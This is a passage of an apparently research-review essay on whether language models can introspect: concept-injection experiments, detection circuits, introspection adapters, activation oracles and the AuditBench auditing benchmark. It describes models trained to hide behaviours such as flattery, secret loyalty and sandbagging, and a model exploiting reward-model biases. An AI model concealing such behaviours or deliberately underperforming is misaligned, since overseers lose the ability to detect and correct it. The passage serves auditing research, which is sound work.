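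Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried questions closer to the original. They asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, whether a *different* model had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, an injection led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where its answers about itself and about others differed, it still said yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so a tendency to agree explains only part of the effect.

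Another way to avoid the problem is to ask the model where the injection was. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. At the best setting it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. When they made the alteration six layers later, its accuracy was 37.7%.

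The task may be easy, so this result may be less impressive than it sounds next to Lindsey's 20%. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered, and the classifier was right 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier already scored 98.3% while the model itself was still guessing. It even scored 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. An injection therefore leaves a conspicuous trace that the network's basic design carries forward. A model that learns to report this trace may still be unable to report anything else about its processing.

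### Noticing something without knowing what

In Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment, Qwen detected injections in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, and 74.8% of them were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept, such as "sea" for "ocean".

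Three further experiments supported a separation between detecting an injection and identifying it:

- The researchers put the concept word in the model's mouth earlier in the conversation. This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often.
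- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. If the injection continues, it may gradually push the model towards the right word. They compare this detecting and guessing to an influential theory in psychology that people notice something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was.

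A model that can't identify a disturbance may also attribute it to the wrong source. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that take images as well as text. Each model had to report separately what it saw and whether it had an injected thought. With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B correctly reported the injected concept as a thought in 35% of trials, with three false alarms in 972. None of the five other models showed a comparable ability. When the image contained an unrelated object, Gemma's success rate fell to 3%.

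Doubling the injection strength raised the share of trials in which Gemma reported *seeing* the concept from 23% to 51%. Up to 87% of ordinary captions of real photographs mentioned injected objects that were not in the picture. A robot makes the same kind of error when it mistakes a slipped tilt sensor for a sloping floor, because a fault in the system ends up in its description of the world.

### A circuit that says no by default

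Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study with Lindsey among its authors, traced how detection works in Gemma. They used a separately trained approximation of parts of the network that breaks its activity down into *features*, units that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. Their account has four steps:

1. When nothing unusual is happening, "gate" features push the model towards answering no.
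2. An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it. Each one responds to changes in a particular direction.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer yes.

To test this, Macar and colleagues reset the main gates to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept when made to guess fell less, from 58% to 46%, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and identification are largely separate. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

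The circuit does more than detect whether a vector points towards "yes". If it did only that, the model could not detect both a vector and its exact opposite. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model could detect and injected the difference between them in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs.

The main prompts produced no false positives, though vaguer prompts produced some. The ability also depended on how the model had been trained. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 42% of the time whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested versions of OLMo from successive training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, OLMo still could not tell injections from controls. It gained the ability after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of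 answers with one marked as better. When the researchers shuffled which answer was marked as better, the ability almost disappeared.

Rubin and colleagues' model, by contrast, located altered sentences without assistant training. But every trial in their test contained an alteration, so the test did not measure whether the model could detect when there was none. Preference training may mainly teach a model when to report that there is no alteration.

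In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered the activations at one of ten positions in the text, or at none, and asked smaller versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma to name the position or answer "none". The models correctly named 44% to 66% of altered positions, depending on the model. On unaltered text, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of cases on average, but this varied greatly with how the positions were labelled. When the researchers numbered the positions in random order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered texts.

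Zou and colleagues found two groups of *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" influence which position it names. When they combined gate activity from a change injected at one position with router activity from a change injected at another, the model named the router's position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate's position at most 5% of the time.

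Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that had much effect. However, the tasks in the two studies differ. Naming a position requires moving information across the text, while answering yes or no may not. Both studies describe a stage that determines whether the model reports anything, but they do not show that all models use the same circuit.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

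A model may register an injection and still deny it. Developers train assistants to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also teaches them to deny having internal states. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. In a separate experiment, they trained a single vector and added it to the activations in every trial. This raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false positives.

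The prompt can also have a large effect on whether a model reports an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored traces. With a plain question, the probability that the model answered "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only 0.8% without one.

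They also examined what the model would have answered if its processing had stopped at an earlier layer. The probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% near the end of the network but dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

The stored traces also carried some information about which concept was injected. Readings from a late layer provided up to 1.66 bits, depending on the prompt, of the log₂ 9 (about 3.17) bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts. Some concepts, such as programming, were easy to recover, while cats and bread never were. Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't prove recognition, because an injection can make "programming" more probable than the other options without the model detecting the injection.

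The effect of the prompt is hard to predict. A prompt that wrongly said the researchers had changed the model's weights worked about as well as the correct description. For Llama-70B, the helpful document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, where chance is 50%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its processing is normal, and one persuasive prompt will not make denials reliable for every model.

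### When the text gives the answer away

Other experiments use labels calculated from a model's activations. In a 2025 study, Ji-An and colleagues showed models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. Each description was labeled 0 or 1 depending on where the model's activations fell along a chosen direction. They reported that, after enough examples, models could predict the labels of new descriptions.

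Singh and colleagues argue that a model can do this without reading its own internal states. If the direction separates right actions from wrong ones, the model can notice that the kind actions have one label and the cruel ones the other. To test this, they shuffled the right-and-wrong labels before calculating the direction. The new direction was still present in the activations but no longer had an obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

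Researchers also tested labels based on the main direction in which a model's activations vary. Classifiers that were given only the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as the model did. The result was the same in another study, where the labels described how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a false claim in its prompt. A classifier given only names such as "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the model. A model could still have access to such states, but a test can't show this if an outsider can pass it by reading the text.

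Ji-An and colleagues had also claimed that models can *control* their activations, because asking a model to imitate the sentences labelled 1 shifted its activations in the matching direction. But a model can do this by changing what it writes. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues removed this shortcut by having the model write the same sentence 50 times. They adapted a technique that trains people to change their brain activity. After each attempt, the model received a score from 0 to 100, calculated from its activations, and had to make the score as high as possible without being told what it measured.

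In one version, the score rewarded activations that a classifier judged to be positive in sentiment. A second version rewarded negative ones, and a third gave random scores. If the model could control its activations, they should have become more positive in the first version and more negative in the second. On the sentiment task, the activations in the middle layer generally became more positive in all three versions. Across all tasks, models and layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but every effect was small.

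Even some of these differences may not reflect control. If the classifier already rates a sentence as positive, the first version gives it higher scores than the second does, and a series of high scores may itself resemble praise.

Lindsey had found that when Opus 4.1 copied out an unrelated sentence, it represented aquariums more strongly if he told it to think about them than if he told it not to. His prompt named the target, whereas Aoki and colleagues' models had to discover it from the scores. Aoki and colleagues point out that failing their test doesn't prove that a model lacks control, although passing it would have been good evidence of control.

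### Altered activations or an altered prompt?

Concept injection results are harder to explain without internal access, because the prompt contains no sign of the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that the method tests access to something internal. But they object that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would score just as well.

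They therefore added trials that left the activations alone but changed the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to that concept. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 11% of real injection trials and 49% of the trials with this prompt. It reported none in the unaltered trials.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither answer properly describes an obsessive prompt. Singh and colleagues then allowed a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's responses to one of the two wordings they tried.

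| What the researchers altered | "Nothing" | "My activations" | "The prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| The activations | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| The prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When its activations were altered, Llama answered "nothing" in only 22% of trials, so it often detected a change. But it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. With the other wording, it performed near chance and chose "my activations" too often. No model that had passed the two-answer test could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

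Singh and colleagues injected at layer 2 of Llama's 80 layers, where the model detected injections best in the main version of the test. A change so close to the input may resemble altered text more than Lindsey's injections did, so their results call for some caution. Singh and colleagues also say that researchers could probably train models to make the distinction. They conclude only that the existing results don't show that models monitor their own activations.

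### Access without a representation of the state

Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and a report that comes from a *second-order representation*, which is a representation of the system's other states. Concept injection meets the first requirement by design, but a correct report does not show that the second is met. Similarly, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms, but calling the bend a representation of temperature explains little unless something uses the bend to represent temperature.

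Researchers have suggested three kinds of evidence for a second-order representation. A signal that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use the signal for other purposes, such as expressing doubt. Finally, the signal should track the abnormality even when researchers separate the abnormality from its usual signs, such as unusually large activations.

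The circuit studies partly address this by showing that an internal change causes the report through several steps, and that the gates respond to many different concepts. But many of the gate features also respond to ordinary text in which someone answers no, and the evidence carriers for "granite" include features for geological terms. The gates and evidence carriers could be responding to an unusual input in the same way they respond to ordinary text, with nothing in the circuit representing the model's own processing. Recording the gates while a model reads Singh and colleagues' obsessive prompt would show whether they respond specifically to altered activations.

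Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. They follow Lindsey's criteria, which require a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. The report must also be more than a direct translation of the state into words. They test this last condition with the experiments that combined gate and router activity. Resetting the gates to their normal values suppressed reports even when the routers still carried information about the position. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence that the model represents the change as a change in itself. This dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, but whether the signal is useful outside the experiment is a factual question.

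### What an alarm is worth

An alarm can help with diagnosis even if nothing in the model represents it as an alarm, because it can prompt a developer to investigate. How useful it is depends on how often faults occur. Suppose something disturbs a model's activations in one conversation in a thousand, and the version of Gemma without refusals performs as it did in the experiment. In 100,000 conversations, this version would catch 64 of the 100 disturbances and raise about 7,300 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The ordinary version would catch only 11 disturbances but raise few or no false alarms.

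The alarm also wouldn't identify the cause. A model that detects something odd but attributes it to the prompt and its activations equally often is like the robot that can't tell a short leg from a slipped sensor. A developer could distinguish these causes by running the same text through a clean copy of the model. If the copy also raises the alarm, the text is probably the cause. Models can sometimes identify the sentence where a disturbance occurred, but this doesn't show which part of the network or software caused it.

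A developer with access to a model's activations may not need to ask the model about its internal states. Rubin and colleagues' classifier found the altered sentence more reliably than the model did, although it needed training on labelled examples of the disturbance.

Finally, an injection is a temporary addition to a network that otherwise works as usual, while a defect lasts. If the circuit detects departures from the model's normal processing, it may miss a defect that has become part of that processing. For example, if a model learned in training to flatter its users, flattery would be normal for it, and the circuit might detect nothing unusual.

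## Getting a model to report defects it has learned

A model that learned flattery in training may have no abnormal activations to notice, but it might still be able to answer "Do you flatter people?" To check such answers, researchers give the model a habit themselves through *fine-tuning*, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. They then ask the model about itself.

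### What models report without extra help

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no example contained such a description. Models trained to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead of broad traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary shoppers. "Macbeth" always chose between two condos, for example, and "Thor" between two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the shopper took the one with the higher score:

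score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

Here *a* is an option's value on an attribute and *w* is the shopper's weight for it, drawn at random between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, he favours bright condos with low ceilings. The models were shown 50 choices by each shopper but never the weights.

The researchers used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

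The models could not have guessed these answers from common sense, because the weights were random and a shopper was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because the conversations in which they reported the weights contained no choices. The original models' answers to the same questions had almost no relation to the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01).

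A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the shoppers, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75. The best result they cite for people is about 0.80.

These controls exclude guessing, but they don't show how the models produce their reports. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the weights without looking inward. Singh and colleagues add that a report could come from a stored fact about the model's preferences instead of from the process that makes the choice. A stored fact could go out of date if later training changed the choices.

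*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions change when training changes their behavior. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 this way, then reversed the effect with more training. The misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original and repaired models. This is encouraging, but the ratings could be right by accident, since a model that has learned to give wrong answers may call itself harmful because that looks like the wrong answer.

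*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a single vector to a model's activations can reproduce the whole effect. This may be because a push towards risk affects everything a model writes, including its descriptions of itself. That would also explain why, as Kutsyk and Zieliński report in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), unaided self-description works much less well for habits that appear only under a narrow condition. These are also the habits that ordinary testing is most likely to miss.

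### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to report what they had learned. They made thousands of copies of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret code. One copy mentioned basketball if a message began with "Your SEP code is 432" and otherwise answered normally. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, to make each copy name its own topic when asked. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning because the adapter interprets the difference between a copy's weights and the original's.

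They tested the adapter on 100 copies it had not encountered in training, without entering the codes. A second language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For one version of Qwen, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

But the adapter's skill was narrow. When Goel and colleagues applied it to copies trained on news stories, it scored 1.25 at summarising the headlines. An adapter trained on the news stories did equally badly on hidden topics. They also trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, and these failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. A developer would therefore learn that the model has a hidden interest in basketball but not which code triggers it. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model may only need to activate a habit slightly to describe it, whereas to name the code it must work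 backwards from a mechanism that only recognises the code.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended this approach to larger models and more varied behaviour. Their procedure has five steps:

1. They choose a behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, and write a short description of it in the first person.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on examples of the behaviour. They repeat this for hundreds of behaviours in up to eight categories, including harmful role-play and habits with a trigger. To avoid giving the answer away, they remove explicit mentions of the behaviour from the examples and mix in ordinary conversations.
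3. They train one shared adapter across all the copies, so that each copy describes its own behaviour when asked a general question such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?"
4. They apply the adapter to copies held back from step 3, and a language model scores the resulting reports from 1 to 10. They pair reports that score at least 7 with reports that score at least 2 points lower, and train the adapter to prefer the better one. This is meant to reduce invented behaviours.
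5. They attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same original model and ask it the same kind of question.

In step 3, training minimises the loss

L(*A*) = −average of log P(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)

*M* is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave copy *i* its behaviour, and *A* is the adapter. P is the probability that the three combined answer the question *x* with the correct description *y*. An example adds 0.11 to the total before averaging if this probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training changes only *A*, which is the same for every copy, so the loss can be low only if the information about how the copies differ comes from the copies themselves.

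### How well the adapters work

The main test was AuditBench, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built from 56 models. Each was fine-tuned to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and also trained not to confess it. An AI investigator chats with a model, uses one additional tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right.

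The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a method in which another model writes many openings of plain text for the suspect model to continue, which would cut the adapter's lead to about one point. With chat alone, the success rate was 35.5%.

Half of the AuditBench models also learned their behaviour from documents that describe it. A correct report from one of these models may simply repeat those documents. Betley and Plunkett designed their experiments to exclude this possibility.

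Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases of its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never reported the aim behind all of them, which was to get high scores. Each of the adapter's training examples had named a single behaviour, so the training had not taught it to look for a common cause. A developer would still have to infer that aim from the reported behaviours.

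In another test, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. For seven of them, the adapter's reports led to a correct description of the harmful compliance at least once. The reports never mentioned the cipher.

Larger models gave better reports. In the Qwen family, when adapters were tested on new behaviours from categories they had trained on, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. On AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model were right in only about 10% of their reports, and adding more than five categories of training examples did not help.

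Adapters are also worse at finding defects that the model already had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. When they added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% of answers for one behaviour and 26% for the other. When the behaviour was already part of the original model, the rates were 8% and 10%. The adapter learns to report differences between copies of the model, so it gets no practice in reporting a behaviour that every copy shares. It still helped, since neither model ever reported the behaviour without an adapter.

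### What one positive report is worth

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs below its ability, for instance to hide a dangerous skill from evaluators. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two sandbagging models that ten other detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, the models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

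A claim of sandbagging is therefore about twice as likely from a true case. Suppose that 1% of models sandbag and a developer asks each of 10,000 models one question. The 100 sandbaggers produce 33 claims and the 9,900 others produce 1,564, so only 33 of 1,597 claims, or 2%, are true. Bayes' rule gives the result for other starting points:

| Share of models that sandbag | Chance that a model claiming to sandbag really does |
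|---|---|
| 50% | 68% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

Asking more questions helps only up to a point, because models differ in how often they claim to be sandbagging. If every sandbagger made the claim in 33% of its answers and every other model in 15.8%, 100 questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. But if a model that isn't sandbagging makes the claim in 40% of its answers, asking it more questions won't lower that rate.

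Both rates are uncertain. Shenoy and colleagues had only two true cases and no harmless models for comparison, because all the models in the 15.8% group had some other concerning behaviour. The reports also got the details wrong. They typically claimed that the model would fail at some subject unless it received a password. The adapter's training examples included that kind of sandbagging, but these models had learned a different kind.

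### Invented behaviours

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapters often report behaviours from their own training even when the model has none of them. Kutsyk and Zieliński measured the problem on eight versions of a Qwen model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each version 100 questions, collected five answers per question, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five was right.

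The adapter's hit rate ranged from 100%, for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies, to zero, for one that switched to French altogether. At least 99% of the answers for the second model named a behaviour it did not have, as did 59% of answers across all eight models. The hit rate also depended on how a model had learned its habit. With a different fine-tuning recipe for the French phrases, it fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. A developer who doesn't already know what a model has learned cannot tell whether the adapter's answer is right.

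Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each suspect model, using the data that model was fine-tuned on. They subtract the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on this data, which gives a direction that should represent what the model has learned. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. Another loss term penalizes the model for performing a learned habit, such as answering in French, when it should be describing it.

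This raised the average hit rate from 39% to 66% and reduced inventions to 29% of answers. When people checked the automatic scoring, the reduction in inventions was smaller, but the new method still did better.

Anyone with the training data could find many of these habits by reading it. A self-report is more useful when the model has learned something broader than its examples show. One model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions but, under certain instructions, also gave false answers to other questions. The automatic judge classed 420 of its 500 self-reports as broad, such as "I tend to say things that are not true". Human raters accepted only about 30% of those.

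Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested versions of the French-switching model from successive stages of its training. The hit rate stayed at 8% or below while the model had barely learned the habit, and exceeded 50% once it had largely learned it. The data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned and did not just summarize the data.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

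In all these experiments, researchers had chosen the behaviour in advance. Real defects are often by-products of training, as when a company trains a model on customer-service conversations and unintentionally weakens its refusals of dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues used 213 fine-tuned models that other people had uploaded to the sharing site Hugging Face.

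They gave these models and the two originals 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and scored how far each answer complied. They used the change in the average score to measure whether fine-tuning had made a model safer or riskier in each category, then trained adapters to report these changes. The collection included both intended and accidental changes, and the adapters had to report both.

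A standard introspection adapter receives the same input as the layer it is attached to and adds its own output to the layer's. It has no separate access to what fine-tuning changed there. Goel and colleagues had already named this lack of access to the original model as a weakness. The *Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter* of Yoshida and colleagues computes each layer's output as

output = *h* + *F*(*h*, Δ*h*)

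where *h* is what the original weights produce, Δ*h* is what the fine-tuning adds, and *F* is the function that the adapter learns. It can therefore compare the two directly.

The hardest test used new models and new categories. The adapter had to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

| Method | Accuracy for Qwen | Accuracy for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
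| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| A classifier that reads the activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The delta-aware adapter had a real advantage for Qwen. For Gemma, it barely beat a method that ignores the model, and it scored lower than the standard adapter (26.3 against 36.7) on a measure that gives the three answers equal weight. It was probably giving the most common answer most of the time.

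The classifier did best on average when the models were familiar and only the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for self-report. They see its advantage in written reports, which a classifier cannot produce. Models with either kind of adapter wrote much better reports than unaided models, and those with the delta-aware adapter consistently wrote the best ones.

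### Reading the activations from outside

A developer can also have a different system describe the model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this. An activation oracle receives activations recorded from another model and a question such as "What is the assistant's goal?" They trained it on about a million simpler tasks, including predicting the text that came before or after the recorded activations.

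In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for interpreting activations. In another test, models followed hidden instructions in their prompts, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier technique. The oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

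However, an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading from the activations and then answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Reconstructing the text cannot explain the success with secret words, because those words were not in it. But if a developer asks an oracle whether a model is being dishonest, the answer might be based only on the text of the conversation, as in the experiments where classifiers matched models by using the input alone.

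With the outside approach, the suspect model doesn't write the report, so training it not to confess doesn't directly affect the answer. An oracle also doesn't require hundreds of models with known defects. On AuditBench, though, the best tool that worked with activations reached only 44% in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, 15 points below the introspection adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool that does well by itself can contribute little to an investigation, because the investigator may underuse it or fail to separate its useful results from noise.

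### Is the model still reporting on itself?

Self-report and outside reading are more similar than they sound. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the original model with an adapter added. A model with an introspection adapter is built the same way, except that it also includes the fine-tuning under investigation. The main difference is that the oracle receives activations from a separate run, while the introspection adapter works inside the suspect model as it answers.

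Shenoy and colleagues believe their adapters bring out knowledge the models already have. Their best evidence is that an adapter that only adds one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in a 14-billion-parameter model. The vector is the same for every model, so it cannot contain any particular model's defect.

Even so, an adapter can contribute a list of likely defects. The false claims about passwords and the invented behaviours both suggest that adapters sometimes match a model to the nearest item in their training. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing an existing ability. They also expect a model to interpret its own activations better than other models can because it already works with them, which doesn't require a separate capacity for introspection.

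In Kutsyk and Zieliński's method, the model does even less of the work. The researchers calculate the direction that represents the defect, and the adapter keeps it active. As in concept injection, the active direction could make the model mention the defect without detecting anything.

Binder and colleagues say a model introspects only if it reports facts about itself that cannot be derived from its training data. Reporting a habit of switching to French would not count, because another model could learn about the habit from the same data. Reporting a broader tendency to lie might count if nobody could have predicted that tendency from the trivia questions. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters achieve introspection in this sense.

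A developer looking for faults can set the definition aside and ask whether the defect causes the report. To test this, the developer can remove the defect, keep the adapter, and ask the model again. If the report remains, it came from the adapter or from general knowledge about language models. If it disappears, the report was evidence of the defect, whether the model or the adapter contributed more to producing it. But once the developer detaches the adapter, the model answers as it did before, so the developer has a diagnosis but the model has no better self-model to act on.

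## Acting on a self-diagnosis

A diagnosis is useful only if it leads to action. A system that detects a possible defect in itself can abstain, hand the task to a person, try again, correct its output, or change the faulty part of itself.

### Choosing a response

The pump-diagnosis program saves $100 by replacing the right part and loses $300 by replacing the wrong one. Suppose a mechanic charges $40 to take over a case and is right 95% of the time. Handing over a case is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 − 40 = $40 on average.

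| Chance that the program is right | Act | Abstain | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$60 | $0 | $40 |
| 70% | −$20 | $0 | $40 |
| 80% | $20 | $0 | $40 |
| 90% | $60 | $0 | $40 |

The program should act when its chance of being right is above 85%, and otherwise call the mechanic. If there is no mechanic, it should act above 75% and otherwise leave the pump alone. These thresholds help only if the program's confidence is accurate.

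Trying again takes few resources, but it helps only if the second attempt can turn out differently and the program can identify the better attempt. If both diagnoses have a 70% chance of being right and the program picks one at random, its chance of picking a correct diagnosis is still 70%. A lasting defect also tends to cause the same mistake on the second attempt.

Changing the system costs more, but only once. If a $5,000 repair raised the program's accuracy from 70% to 90%, each diagnosis would be worth $60 instead of the $40 from handing over, so the repair would pay for itself after 250 pumps. But a bad change would affect every later diagnosis.

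A system can also express doubt without acting on it. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on AbstentionBench, which includes questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. Models trained to reason often did worse than ordinary models at declining to answer them. Some expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a confident answer anyway.

### Handing over to a person

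Xu's monitor for office agents steps in when an agent repeats itself or takes too long, and is also meant to prepare the person who takes over. It passes on the original request, the conversation, any partial results and the state of the task, along with a summary of what the agent was trying to do and which warning sign appeared. The design also lets the monitor hand over a task at the outset if the task is ambiguous or the stakes are high.

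The test gives little evidence that this works, because only one of the monitor's three handovers succeeded. The monitor also missed nearly all the failures it was supposed to predict, since at least 83 of the 85 failed tasks never reached a person.

### Agents that estimate their own competence

An agent that expects to fail can also look for a better plan. *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) describes two agents that do this. In the first, a language model writes five possible continuations of its work at each step. A small network, trained on earlier successes and failures, estimates the chance that each will complete the task, and the agent takes the first action of the one with the highest estimate. In one task, the agent had to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Once the agent was holding the bowl, the network scored going to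 the sink at 0.87 and picking the bowl up again at about 0.63.

Valiente and Pilly compared this agent with two others on 134 new household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

| Agent | Success before practice | Success after five practice attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which reasons and acts in turn | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion, which also writes notes on past attempts | 45% | 51% |
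| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

Self-assessment may explain only a small part of MUSE's lead. Before practice, its self-assessment network predicted success or failure with 60% accuracy, yet the agent already succeeded 84% of the time. Valiente and Pilly had fine-tuned its main language model on successful attempts, and they credit this training with helping MUSE outperform the other agents. During practice they updated only the self-assessment network, whose accuracy rose to 85%. MUSE's success rate rose by six points, but so did Reflexion's, and Reflexion has no such network. Both agents write notes on past attempts, so the notes could account for MUSE's improvement.

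The second agent controls a simulated robot arm. It imagines the next ten steps and repeatedly adjusts its internal state *s* to raise the predicted chance of success:

*s* ← *s* + β∇ Σ ψᵢ(*s*)

Here ψᵢ is the predicted chance of finishing within the first *i* fifths of the time limit, ∇ gives the direction in which the sum rises fastest, and β sets the size of the adjustment. This agent solved seven of ten new tasks, while Dreamer-v3, the same agent without self-assessment, solved none. The comparison is cleaner than the one in ALFWorld, although MUSE, unlike Dreamer-v3, also learned from a signal that marked each success.

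### Finding an error and fixing it

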